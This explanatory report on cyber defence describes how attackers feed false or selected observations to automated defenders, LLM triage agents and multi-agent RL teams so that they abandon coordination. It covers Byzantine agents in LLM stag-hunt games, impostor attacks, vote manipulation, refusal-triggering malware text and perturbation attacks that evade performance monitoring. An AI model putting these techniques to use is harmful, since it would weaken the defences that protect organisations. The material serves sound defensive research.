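# How attackers can deceive automated defence systems into withdrawing from coordination

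## What automated defenders see, and why they work together

An automated defence system is software, or a software-controlled robot, that detects attacks and responds to them with little or no human involvement. Many of these systems depend on one another. They pass on alerts, vote on what an alert means, divide a network into territories and block intruders together. This works only while enough of them take part.

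An attacker can break up the group without breaking into any of its members. Defenders act on observations, and outsiders supply some of what they observe. A web server's log, for instance, records requests that outsiders chose to send. Perception manipulation means feeding a defender false or selected observations until it draws wrong conclusions about the world or its partners. If this makes the defender stop contributing, the result is an induced withdrawal.

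### Four kinds of automated defender

An intrusion prevention system compares the network traffic passing through it with signatures (patterns of known attacks) and drops whatever matches. Playbooks apply the same principle to whole computers. A playbook is a script that carries out a fixed response when a signature matches. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) notes that playbooks already isolate computers, or reinstall them from a clean copy, without human involvement.

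Endpoint tools monitor individual computers. Microsoft describes a case at QNET, a direct-selling company, in which its Defender product cut a computer off the network 128 seconds after the first alert. A user had opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows utility to fetch more code. Two detection engines raised alerts within the same second. The software took 102 seconds to correlate them and choose isolation, and 26 seconds later the computer could reach only Defender's management service. The isolation expires after a time, and staff can lift it earlier. Microsoft puts the threshold for acting at 99% precision, which would mean that about one isolation in a hundred affects a healthy computer. This is Microsoft's figure for its own product, and precision depends on the mix of cases, so it would fall if someone deliberately produced the signals that trigger isolation.

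Language models now do part of the sorting of alerts, known as triage. Microsoft sells a *Security Alert Triage Agent* that classifies alerts as malicious or false alarms and closes the false alarms automatically. According to its documentation, the agent is generally available for suspicious e-mails that users report and in preview for cloud alerts. The reliability of such agents depends heavily on how they investigate. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack, of which 225 belonged to the attack. Every design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The agents tended to treat an empty search result as a sign that an alert was harmless. When their searches for surrounding activity found no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the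 attack alerts.

Reinforcement learning produces a defender by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule that maps observations to actions) to get more reward. Training takes place in simulators because nobody can let a learner make its mistakes on a working network under live attack. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning, so almost all the evidence about such defenders comes from simulation.

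### The CAGE challenges

The most widely used simulations are the CAGE challenges. TTCP, a defence-research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, has run them since August 2021. The first two had a single defender for a small company network, and the third had several defenders for a network of drones (*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, 2023). The fourth, CAGE 4, returned to a company-style network but used a team of defenders. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues explain in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that it used a team because a single agent scales badly to a large network.

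TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* describes a military base that coordinates drone patrols. Four defenders guard one security zone each, and a fifth guards the three zones of the headquarters. Nobody guards the contractor's network, where the attacker always keeps a foothold. A defender can inspect a computer, plant a decoy service, remove malicious processes, restore a computer to a clean state, or block traffic between its zone and another. The team starts at zero and can only lose points. It loses them when the attacker disrupts a service or when ordinary users cannot work, even if a defender's own block or restoration stopped them.

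CAGE 4 scores should be read with some caution. Rice and colleagues reran the two defenders whose developers had released them, and found that the scores of two identical copies of one policy could differ by up to 14.9 points over the same 100 simulated episodes. Only 4.65 points separate first and second place on the leaderboard. They also found that when a command reaches a defender still busy with its previous action, the simulator discards the command without an error message and records "Sleep", the entry for an agent that does nothing. Anyone looking for withdrawal in those records could therefore mistake a busy defender for one that has stopped taking part.

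### State and observation

None of these systems sees the attacker directly. The usual formal description of their position is the partially observable Markov decision process, which Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, write as a list of seven parts:

(S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ)

S is the set of states the network can be in, and A the set of actions open to the defender. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the network moves to state s′ when the defender takes action a in state s. R contains the possible rewards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much a later reward counts beside an earlier one. Ω is the set of possible observations. The observation model O(o | s, a) gives the probability that the defender receives observation o, given the state and its action. The defender looks for the policy with the highest expected value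 of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

but it must choose its actions from what it has observed, without access to s.

The gap between s and o is large because a single workstation's disk may hold a terabyte of state, so designers reduce the network to a few features, often one bit per computer for "compromise detected". Hicks and colleagues warn that irrelevant features may enlarge the attack surface, the set of places where an attacker can interfere. The features that remain show the effects of an attack. Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) trained defenders on the first two CAGE challenges. *Ask the Expert*, their paper, describes the defender's alerts and telemetry (the logs, counters and events that machines report about themselves) as signs of what a compromise has done. These signs never include the attacker's location or plans.

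In CAGE 4, the defender of a single zone receives only 92 numbers each turn, according to TTCP's documentation. One gives the phase of the mission, 59 describe the zone, and 32 are message bits from the other four defenders. Of the 59 that describe the zone, nine identify it, 18 show which parts of the network its firewall blocks and which it should block, and the remaining 32 cover up to sixteen computers, with one bit each for a suspicious process and for a suspicious connection. An ordinary user's work sets off a false alert 1% of the time. An attacker's fast scan of a computer triggers an alert 75% of the time, and a slow scan 25%.

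The designers meant those two scans as a trade between speed and stealth, but an attacker can also scan loudly to make the defender see alerts. The formal model obscures this a little because its "environment" includes everything except the defender, which makes the attacker's habits part of O. A defender trained against one fixed attacker has learned what an alert means with that attacker, and a different attacker can change that meaning.

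How much of a defender's input an outsider can write depends on access. Some channels require only an internet connection. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules that fire on web-server errors, which the attacker's own requests had caused. Anyone with an e-mail account can send the kind of message that users report to a triage agent. Altering internal telemetry usually requires a foothold inside the network. In *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) describe attackers who disturb telemetry so that automated defences overreact, even shutting down the service they protect. They present this threat as the reason for their own design, but their main result is a low false-alarm rate on recorded traffic, which does not establish how often the attack succeeds.

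### What defenders do together

Defenders pool alerts because a single detector cannot analyse the volume of traffic on a modern network. *A Collaborative Intrusion Detection System Using Snort IDS Nodes* (2025) gives this reason but says collaboration is viable only if trust is guaranteed. That is hard to achieve, because a central collector receives more data than any member but is a single point of failure, while a distributed design puts shared data at risk. *Collaborative Cybersecurity Using Blockchain* (2024), a survey, covers groups that exchange logs and groups that exchange trained detection models. One design in the survey, by Yenugunti and Yau, adds a trust score, a number kept for each partner that determines how far the others rely on it.

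Groups also pool judgement. One of the five designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested investigates the same alert several times and takes a majority vote. In *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents divide the work instead. One inspects behaviour, others query outside systems, and a last one combines the findings into a decision. Tsegai and colleagues later built a team of four agents, in which one proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a judge decides. The team missed only 3.1% of attack alerts, although it sent more alerts to human analysts than the single agents did. It performed worse with a member missing. When the researchers removed the judge, the team's F1 score (which combines missed attacks and false alarms, and is 1 at best) fell from 0.952 to 0.895.

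Defenders that divide up territory depend less on each other. CAGE 4 defenders can warn each other in 8-bit messages, and *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024) reports some benefit from warnings about computers that had touched a decoy. It also observes that each defender can mostly guard its own zone with little coordination. CAGE 4 is therefore a weak test of how much a group loses when cooperation ends.

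Joint action also requires defenders to agree about the facts. To contain an intruder across several zones, several defenders have to block the same source. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates this with a combat game in which agents win by attacking the weakest enemy together. If small disturbances make each agent perceive a different enemy as the weakest, the agents split their fire even though all are still trying to cooperate.

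### A convoy under false directions

In *Towards autonomous cyber-defence*, Cheah, Stone and colleagues simulated a military convoy in which a driver steers the leading truck and an automated truck follows. Inside each vehicle, modules for navigation, satellite positioning, media and other functions publish messages on a shared data bus. The bus standard does not authenticate modules by default, so an insider who hijacks one can publish false positions that divert the leading truck and the convoy behind it.

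The defence, Co-Decyber, attaches small learned agents to the modules. One kind refuses messages from a given participant, another disables the network port of its own module, and a third resets the navigation unit. Recovery can require two of them to act in the right order. The navigation unit filters out positions too far from its current estimate, so if false messages have shifted that estimate, it may reject true positions as noise. One agent must block the source of the false messages before another agent's reset can bring the vehicle back on course.

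An isolating agent and a resetting agent together saved the mission when the attack came from the media module or from one of the two positioning modules. When it came from the other positioning module, the isolating agent cut off the healthy distance sensor instead, the false messages continued, and the run scored zero. The researchers also report that single agents which isolated, blocked or cut power achieved the full score in the attack scenario, so the case is stronger evidence that agents can divide this work than that they need to.

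Early in training, some agents learned to disable modules at the start, before any attack could begin. This left the other agents with nothing to do, so they learned to do nothing. The reward was based on arrival times and cargo, not on whether the vehicle's systems stayed available; Cheah and colleagues plan to add availability. All this took place in simulation with a scripted attack detector. The agents coordinated only within a vehicle, and coordination across the whole convoy is future work.

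### Four forms of withdrawal

A defender withdraws when it stops contributing to coordination. It may leave a joint plan, as a CAGE 4 defender would by keeping open a connection that its partners are trying to close. It may also exclude a partner, as a convoy agent does when it blocks every message from one module. *GroupGuard* (2026), a study of attacks on groups of language-model agents, describes colluding members who try to get one target excluded by attacking its credibility, whether or not the target is right.

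A defender may also refuse a task. Language models refuse when their safety training or a filter classifies the content as forbidden, and some malware contains text meant to trigger a refusal. Finally, a defender may isolate itself, for example by blocking all traffic between its own zone and the rest of the network.

Any of these can be the right move. The convoy needed an agent to cut off the hijacked module, and a computer that runs an intruder's code should be disconnected. Withdrawing on false evidence does harm, and the CAGE 4 penalties suggest how much. In the first phase of the mission, the team loses three points for each failed attempt to reach a service in a restricted zone and one point for each disruptive action by the attacker there. A defender that seals off a healthy restricted zone can therefore lose points faster than the team would have lost them to an intrusion.

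### The argument in four premises

The claim that attackers can deceive defenders into a damaging withdrawal rests on four premises:

1. Attackers write part of what defenders observe.
2. A defender takes part only while it believes its partners reliable enough.
3. An attacker can cheaply push that belief, or a safety rule, past its limit.
4. The resulting withdrawal costs the defenders more than continued cooperation would.

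"Believes" here means only having an estimate computed from observations, such as a trust score. "Reliable enough" refers to the coordination threshold, the lowest believed reliability at which taking part is still better for the defender than acting alone. If a defender follows a playbook, which involves no estimate of its partners, the attacker targets the rule that triggers the response. The effort required matters because an attacker who must first capture half the network gains little by deceiving the rest. Even a successful deception that takes little effort may do no damage, because a group may manage well without the partner it dropped, and a short isolation may have almost no effect.

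The evidence for these premises comes from separate bodies of research. Work on forged measurements and alerts covers what data attackers can write, and game theory covers when a defender gains by leaving a group. Experiments with learned agents and language models, along with malware found in use, help show how easily attackers can undermine a defender's beliefs or rules. Few studies measure how much the withdrawal harms the group. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes research on the security of interacting AI agents as fragmented across cybersecurity, game theory, distributed systems and several other fields. Results from these fields seldom involve the same defender, attacker or measure of loss, so each premise may hold in some system without all four holding in any one.

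## When a defender does better to leave the group

A defender that joins its partners in blocking an intruder uses turns that it could have spent on its own zone, and the effort may be wasted if one partner leaves a route open. Whether joining is worthwhile depends on how likely the partners are to join too. Game theorists study this choice with the stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. A share of the stag is worth more than a hare, but a hunter who goes after the stag with too few companions gets nothing.

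The game has two stable outcomes, one where everyone hunts the stag and one where everyone hunts hares. In either case, no hunter gains by switching alone. A group can therefore be stuck hunting hares, the worse outcome, although no member is making a mistake. An attacker can push it there by changing what the members expect of one another, without changing what cooperation is worth.

### The coordination threshold

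Suppose that joint action succeeds if at least M of N defenders take part. Let R be the payoff of success, F the payoff for taking part in a failed attempt, and H the safe payoff for acting alone. A defender that puts the chance of enough others joining at S can expect SR + (1 − S)F from taking part. This is at least as good as acting alone when

S(R − F) ≥ H − F

so the chance of success, times the gain over failure, must be at least the safe payoff's gain over failure. If success pays 10, failure 0 and acting alone 4, S must be at least 0.4.

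S in turn depends on how reliable the defender believes its partners to be. Let q be the believed probability that any one partner takes part. If the partners decide independently, the chance that at least M − 1 of the other N − 1 join is

S = Σ C(N − 1, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ᴺ⁻¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = M − 1 to k = N − 1

where C(N − 1, k) counts the ways of picking k partners. The coordination threshold is the value of q at which S is just high enough. For five defenders who must all join, S is q⁴, and the threshold is the fourth root of 0.4, or about 80%. If four of the five suffice, a defender needs only three of its four partners. S is then 4q³(1 − q) + q⁴, and the threshold falls to about 56%.

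| Believed reliability of each partner | Expected payoff if all five must join | Expected payoff if four suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 9.5 |
| 75% | 3.2 | 7.4 |

Acting alone is worth 4 to a defender. An attacker who lowers the defender's belief in each partner from 90% to 75% therefore ends cooperation if all five must join, but not if four are enough. Larger unanimous groups are more fragile. With ten defenders, each does better to leave once its belief in each partner falls below about 90%. Discrediting one partner can also be enough. If a defender in the unanimous group of five still rates three partners at 90%, it will leave once its belief in the fourth falls below about 55%.

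The formula assumes that partners fail independently. If a single cause would keep all of them away, S is q, and the threshold is 40% under either rule. A defender that wrongly assumes independence would leave a unanimous group much too early.

An attacker can also manipulate how difficult defenders believe the task is. At a belief of 75%, a defender that thinks four participants are enough will join, and one that thinks all five are needed will not. Economists have studied a similar manipulation in models of uprisings, where a regime falls if enough citizens take part and, like the attacker here, distorts what they know about its strength. Edmond (2013) shows that, for a fixed number of signals, sufficiently precise ones make the regime harder to overthrow, even though citizens know about the manipulation. Li, Song and Zhao (2022), in *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation*, find that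 the regime does best by telling some citizens its true strength and others a slightly higher figure, which works better than any single public signal. An attacker could do the same to defenders that each read their own telemetry.

### Language models with corrupted reports

In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) compared this threshold with the behaviour of seven language models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Groups of two, three or five copies of one model played a stag hunt for up to four rounds. The payoff was 4 for a successful stag hunt, 0 for a failed one and always 2 for a hare. The agents took turns, each publishing its choice, its confidence and a one-sentence reason.

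The simulator picked some agents at random and reversed their choices. If one of these agents chose the stag, the game counted its choice as the hare, and the other agents read that it had chosen the hare, with a new justification to match. Nobody told the agents that this could happen.

The main results come from groups of five in which three stag hunters were enough for a hunt to succeed. The success rate fell from 97% with one corrupted agent to 12% with four. Most of this drop occurred because the simulator inverted the corrupted agents' choices. If all five agents choose the stag and three of those choices are inverted, only two stag hunters remain. Liu and colleagues therefore also counted how often the group would have succeeded on its original choices. That rate fell from 97% to 78%, so the agents became more cautious, but far less than the drop in actual successes suggests.

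The honest agents may have stayed with the group too long. They earned an average of 1.70 per turn with three corrupted members and 1.44 with four, while hunting hare would have earned them 2 every turn. The prompt may have contributed by telling agents that their goal was to help the group coordinate on the best equilibrium.

To test whether the models behaved as if they had a threshold, the researchers estimated q for each honest choice from the share of visible reports that said "stag", then checked whether the agent did what the formula recommends. Agents followed the formula in 83% of 2,852 cases. The figure was 85% when the estimate gave more weight to speakers whose earlier reports had matched the outcome, a simple form of trust score. Six of the seven models became more likely to choose the stag as the estimate rose past the threshold. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear crossing and followed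 the formula in only 62% of cases. The 83% is hard to judge because the researchers give no score for a rule that always predicts "stag". They also do not claim that any model computes the threshold internally.

The experiment supports the premise that visible reports influence whether an agent takes part. It does not isolate the effect of false reports, because the inversion changed both the reports and the real actions. A direct test of perception manipulation would falsify the transcript while leaving the actions unchanged, which Liu and colleagues leave to future work. They also had no uncorrupted groups of five for comparison.

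### A partner that promises and defects

In a second experiment, the false signal came from a member of the group. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, added a Byzantine agent. In distributed computing, this means a member that may behave arbitrarily, including by telling different lies to different partners. The agent in this experiment followed a fixed script, announcing "stag" every round and then hunting the hare.

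Four agents played five rounds per game, with 20 games per condition and 720 in total. Each round, every agent broadcast one word and then chose to hunt the stag or a hare. If all four hunted the stag, each scored 10; otherwise, the stag hunters scored 0. Hunting a hare always scored 3. The first group was Mixtral, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, and later groups included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Here each agent was prompted to maximise its personal score.

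The first group hunted the stag together in 77% of rounds without a Byzantine agent and in none with one. With a Byzantine agent present, the honest agents chose the stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second and 38% in the last. The rate also fell without one, but only to 85%.

El Mir and colleagues conclude that a single Byzantine agent is enough to eliminate coordination, and that the others cannot recover even after they detect the deception. But the zero coordination follows entirely from the rule that all four must hunt the stag, so any models would have produced it, however they reacted. There was also nothing to recover, because once an agent knows that one partner will defect, S is 0 and the hare is the right choice. Mixtral and DeepSeek, which mostly switched to hares for good, earned 2.42 per round, while Qwen and Llama, which mostly kept trying for the stag, earned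 0.45. If three hunters had been enough, the honest agents could have carried on without the traitor, and each would have needed to believe the other two were only about 55% reliable. El Mir and colleagues acknowledge that the unanimity rule may exaggerate the damage, but they did not test a looser one.

Their half-time defector, which always announced "stag" but hunted the hare with probability one half, is more informative. If the honest agents had ignored the betrayals, the group would have succeeded in about half the rounds and the honest agents would have averaged 5, compared with 3 for hunting hares. Instead, the group succeeded in 12% of rounds and the honest agents averaged 2.37. The margin of error was 0.73 either way, so they did worse than 5 but not necessarily worse than 3. Their stag choices fell from 97% to 48% over the five rounds.

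The rules did not make this loss inevitable. With such a partner, an agent does better by hunting the stag only if the other two are each at least 77% reliable. As each honest agent became less willing to join, the others had more reason to leave. The evidence was true, but it led the group to abandon cooperation that was worth keeping.

Another condition had no scripted traitor. Group cooperation was 5% when the prompt told agents that they could see only their two neighbours' messages, and 0% when it told them that they could see only one central agent's messages. When agents were under the same restrictions but were not told, cooperation was 100% and 80%. El Mir and colleagues conjecture that agents who know that messages are hidden start to worry about the players they cannot see. But the open prompt, which disclosed the restrictions, also asked agents to consider whether it was safe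 to cooperate, and the silent prompt left out the number of players. Even with every message visible, cooperation was 70% under the open prompt and 100% under the silent one. So some of the effect comes from wording, which is itself a warning that a few sentences in a prompt can break up cooperation in a group with no traitor.

Five of these six models date from 2024, and their individual tendencies may not last. GPT-4o's behaviour also varied with group size, as it mostly left for good in groups of four but mostly kept trying in groups of five and six.

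### Attackers who gain from lost cooperation

A defector who only wants points has little reason to betray a group that would pay it 10. Most models of attackers assume a definite prize, such as stolen data or a disabled server. Hirota (2025), in *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility*, describes an adversary whose payoff is the cooperation that others lose:

u = U(ideal) − U(actual)

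U(ideal) is what the players would earn together if they cooperated fully, and U(actual) is what they do earn. In the stag hunt above, full cooperation would have given each honest agent 10 per round. They fell short of that by 2.0 with no defector, by 7.6 with the agent that defected half the time, and by 8.5 with the one that always defected. By this measure, defecting half the time was nearly as good for Hirota's adversary as always defecting.

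Hirota bases the model on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does. Cooperation becomes stable only if the players also value each other's payoffs, and the adversary manipulates how much they do. Only mutual defection is stable when they care little about each other's payoffs, and only cooperation is stable when they care a great deal. Both are stable in the "fragile cooperation band" between these levels, where a push can move the players from one to the other.

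The adversary has three strategies. It destroys cooperation at once if it doesn't expect the gains from cooperation to grow much, or if intervening takes few resources. It gives up if intervening would take more resources than it could gain. If cooperation is becoming more valuable, a patient adversary lets it continue but keeps it fragile, so that it can destroy more value later. Ignoring the resources needed to intervene, waiting is better when δ(1 + g) > 1, where g is the rate at which the gains from cooperation grow each period and δ is the weight the adversary gives to the next period. If the gains grow by 10% per period, δ must exceed about 0.91.

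The fragile band exists only for some payoffs. It appears when defecting against a cooperator yields 5, mutual cooperation 4, mutual defection 2 and cooperating with a defector 0, but not with the textbook values of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In a stag hunt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both already stable without such a band.

Hirota applies the model to social media and political trust and calls the adversary an ideal type, so the model shows that the motive is coherent but not that intruders have it. A state that wants to weaken a rival's defences comes fairly close to this type. A thief disrupts coordination as a means to steal data, and needs the defenders apart only long enough to copy it. The thief would therefore care more about when a defender withdraws than about the total harm the withdrawal causes.

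### Impostors in a network

In the stag hunt everyone depends on everyone else, but earlier work in control engineering studied groups in which each agent deals only with its neighbours. In a networked coordination game, every agent chooses between two conventions, x and y, which could be two communication standards. Two linked agents each get a payoff of 1 + α if they both choose x, 1 if they both choose y, and nothing if their choices differ. At each step one agent reconsiders, and it usually picks the convention with the higher total payoff given its neighbours' current choices. Without interference, the group ends up on the better convention, x.

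*Security Against Impersonation Attacks in Distributed Systems* (Brown, Borowski and Marden, 2017) models an adversary that adds impostors, which pose as neighbours and always play y. Each impostor adds 1 to the payoff that the agent it contacts expects from y. In the long run, this learning process favours the arrangement with the largest total, counting each link's payoff and each impostor's bonus once. A ring of n agents has n links, so the total is n(1 + α) if everyone plays x, and n + k if everyone plays y and there are k impostors. The worse convention, y, therefore wins when α is below k/n. With ten agents and one impostor that stays in place, y wins if x's advantage is less than 10%.

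An impostor that moves is far more effective than one that stays in place. An agent between an x neighbour and a y neighbour would normally choose x, which is worth 1 + α, over y, which is worth 1. An impostor raises the value of y to 2, so the agent switches if α is below 1, and the impostor can then move on to the next agent. Even an impostor that moves at random eventually converts the whole ring if α is below 0.5, and adding more random impostors does not raise that limit unless they reach every agent at once. Three impostors that know the network and everyone's current choices can convert a ring of ten agents for any α below 0.9. Brown and colleagues caution that these results describe the very long run and may be a poor guide to the short term.

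Agents that switch to y are still coordinating, so they have not yet withdrawn. But withdrawal can spread in the same way, because defenders that adjust to their neighbours can pass on the effect of a false signal to members the attacker never contacted.

*The Impact of Complex and Informed Adversarial Behavior in Graphical Coordination Games* (Paarporn, Canty and colleagues, 2019) studies the adversary closest to Hirota's. This adversary tries to minimise the total payoff, and it can promote x to some agents and y to others so that neighbours choose differently. Rings in which each agent has two neighbours are the most vulnerable of the networks compared. If α is 0.5, an adversary that adapts to the agents' choices but does not know the network can reduce the total payoff of a large ring of this kind to two thirds of its maximum, even if it can influence only a small share of the agents.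 If each agent has four neighbours, the same adversary can do no damage. Adapting matters most to an adversary that can influence fewer than half the agents, and knowing the network matters most to one that can influence more.

The best defence also depends on what the attacker wants. *Exploiting an Adversary's Intentions in Graphical Coordination Games* (Collins and Brown, 2020) compares a "malicious" adversary, which minimises the group's welfare, with an "advertiser", which wants as many agents as possible to play y. It mentions unmanned surveillance vehicles as a possible application. The operator has a fixed number of links to place. Against a weak adversary of either kind, joining the agents in one long line is close to the best choice. Against a moderately strong adversary, the best arrangement depends on its aim. An advertiser targets unlinked agents, who are easy to convert, so a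 dense cluster can hold out. In one worked example, the line withstands attacks by up to about 117 impostors, while the cluster withstands an advertiser with up to about 183. An operator that prepares for a malicious adversary gives up much of this advantage.

In *A risk-security tradeoff in graphical coordination games* (Paarporn, Alizadeh and Marden, 2019), the operator can make agents more stubborn by programming them to overvalue x. Suppose x is really worth 50% more than y. Agents that use the true value can lose up to 67% of the best possible total when impostors contact every one of them. If agents treat x as worth over 150% more than y, impostors cannot make them switch to y. But these agents also keep playing x beside neighbours who really have committed to y, and the worst-case loss from that exceeds 40%. Choosing the programmed value at random improves the trade-off without removing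 it. A defender that almost never leaves would have the same problem with a partner that has really failed.

Human groups have similar trouble with hidden opponents. In *Adversarial Coordination on Social Networks*, Hajaj, Yu and colleagues (2018) paid 556 people to play 1,080 games. In each game, 20 players had a minute to agree on a colour, while up to five hidden adversaries earned money if they failed. Players agreed in 58% of games without adversaries, but in only about 15% of those where adversaries sat on the only paths between parts of the network. With five adversaries, letting neighbours exchange messages made agreement 54.5% more likely, even though the adversaries could send misleading ones. Marking a few players as trustworthy helped only when there were many adversaries and players could exchange messages. Players had no safe option to retreat to, so the experiment measures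 blocked agreement rather than withdrawal.

### How closely defence teams resemble these games

The rule that everyone must join suits tasks that fail if any one part fails, such as closing every route an intruder could take. Performance on many other defensive tasks declines more gradually. The alert-sorting team of Tsegai and colleagues kept working without its judge, and CAGE 4 defenders need little from one another. In teams like these, a departure does some harm but doesn't make the others' work useless, so the remaining members have less reason to leave too.

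Payoffs also differ, because each hunter keeps what it catches, whereas defenders in one organisation usually share a result, as the CAGE 4 team shares its score. A member of such a team cannot gain while its partners lose, so it should leave only if the team does better without the joint action, for instance because the alerts behind it are false. The threshold formula still applies if R, F and H stand for the team's results. However, a defender whose designers gave it a private reward may leave when the team needs it. Separate companies that exchange alerts are more like the hunters, since each bears the burden of sharing and can fall back on its own detectors.

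None of these studies takes its payoffs from a working defence team, and the threshold is sensitive to them. In the unanimous group of five, if acting alone were worth 2 instead of 4, the threshold would fall from 80% to 67%, and the defenders would have stayed even after the attacker lowered their belief to 75%. If acting alone were worth 6, the threshold would be 88%, only just below the defenders' original belief of 90%.

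## Accidental failure and failure caused by an attacker

A defender's belief in a partner can fall below the coordination threshold because a cable broke or because an attacker forged a message. Both may look the same to the defender and lead to the same response. A withdrawal is accidental if faults, noise or design mistakes cause it, and induced if the defender would have stayed had an attacker not supplied false or selected observations.

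### How the distinction developed

Older lists of computer risks included both accidents and attacks. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) reproduces a list Neumann published in 1994, which includes both wilful misuse and mistakes in requirements, design, hardware, software and operation.

Researchers in distributed computing classified failures by behaviour instead. A component with a crash fault stops, whereas one with a Byzantine fault, like the Byzantine agent in the stag hunt, may do anything. Lamport, Shostak and Pease described the problem in 1982, and protocols for exact agreement still need at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f Byzantine ones. Byzantine faults can be accidental or deliberate, so the term covers a damaged chip that sends each neighbour a different reading as well as a hijacked one. A protocol designer can therefore prepare for both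 at once, but the classification doesn't help to estimate how often such faults will occur.

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien et al., 2019) divides failures by cause. It lists eleven intentional failures, in which an adversary subverts a system to reach a goal, and six unintentional ones. The same symptom can appear on both lists. When image noise misleads a classifier, the failure is a "common corruption" if the camera produced the noise and a "perturbation attack" if an attacker computed it. The paper defines an unintentional failure as a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome", which is too narrow for defence systems because they can also fail by accident when a sensor breaks or a message is lost.

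Later work still uses this division. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) draws on it in its guidance for organisations that deploy AI. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) describes its list of agent failures as continuing the 2019 work, and Microsoft (2026) added seven categories to the list after a year of test attacks on deployed agents.

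### Five sensors and a majority vote

Suppose five sensors vote on whether an intruder is present, and each is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least three sensors are wrong together, which happens with probability

10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12%. An attacker who controls three of the sensors can produce a wrong majority every time. Even one or two controlled sensors help the attacker a great deal, because ordinary errors then supply the missing votes.

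| Sensors that the attacker makes wrong | Chance of a wrong majority |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12% |
| One | 1.4% |
| Two | 14% |
| Three | 100% |

Adding two more sensors cuts the accidental failure rate sixfold, to about 0.02%. An attacker must then capture four sensors instead of three, but if all seven run the same software with the same flaw, capturing the fourth may take no extra effort.

Accidents can be correlated too. If a single fault made all five sensors wrong together 5% of the time, the majority would also be wrong 5% of the time, so voting would not help. Copies of one language model may share mistakes in this way. Tsegai and colleagues' majority-vote design for sorting alerts still missed over 40% of the attack alerts. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI agents, considers correlated errors caused by an attacker. If one compromised model runs all the redundant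 checkers, the correlation between their errors approaches 1 and the extra checkers stop helping. The proposal assumes that nobody has tampered with its models, and its developers use models from several providers to limit the damage if someone has.

### Errors chosen for their effect

An attacker can also choose where to cause an error. Xu and Ounis (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, found an example while auditing their own voting protocol. Eight honest agents judging a claim split five to three in favour of "insufficient evidence". Two Byzantine agents then brought the vote to a five-all tie by voting "support", and the protocol's published tie-break rule resolved the tie as "support". Two Byzantine votes were enough to reverse the result, although winning outright would have taken three. The two agents had not seen the other votes, so the tie was partly luck.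 An attacker who knows the rule and can read the other votes before voting could create such a tie deliberately.

In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) compared random errors with deliberately chosen ones. In safe multi-agent reinforcement learning, a team learns to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a second quantity, the safety cost, below a limit. The main test was a simulated robotic-hand task with six agents. The researchers selected one, two or three agents at random and changed each number those agents observed by at most 0.06.

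The MinMax attack has two steps. It first searches for which actions by the selected agents would do the most harm even if the healthy agents tried to compensate. It then searches for small changes to the selected agents' observations that would make their policies choose those actions. The table compares random changes with the version of MinMax that directly targets the safety cost, with three agents affected.

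| Training algorithm | Safety cost: undisturbed | Random | Chosen | Reward: undisturbed | Random | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 619 | 597 | 627 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 26.3 | 633 | 610 | 635 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 46.8 | 543 | 502 | 552 |
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 129.8 | 526 | 497 | 538 |

With the first two algorithms, random errors did almost no harm and chosen errors did a lot. With the other two, random errors did as much harm as chosen errors of the same size. In all four cases, random errors lowered the rewards, while chosen errors left them slightly above normal. An operator who monitors only how well the team does its task might therefore notice the accident and miss the attack. Even the accident would be hard to spot in a single run, because the drop of 21 to 41 points is smaller than the reported spread of 46 to 55.

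Planning for the healthy agents' response seems to help the attacker, but the evidence is weak. Against MAPPO-Lag, MinMax raised the safety cost to 21.4, while a simpler attack that ignored this response raised it to 18.6, and both figures have a spread of more than 9.

Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the extra safety cost from one step of attack. The bound grows with the square of the number of affected agents but only linearly with the size of each change, so reaching more agents could matter more than disturbing each one more strongly. The measured safety costs grew more slowly than the bound. For WCMASAC, the safety cost over a whole run rose by about 6, 12 and 19 points with one, two and three affected agents, which is close to linear.

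The attacker in these tests could see the whole simulated world and the inner workings of every policy. Few real attackers would know this much, and random noise requires no knowledge. The tests also measured unsafe actions in robots and vehicles, so they do not show how often errors chosen by an attacker would make a defender withdraw.

### Redundancy against a coordinated deception

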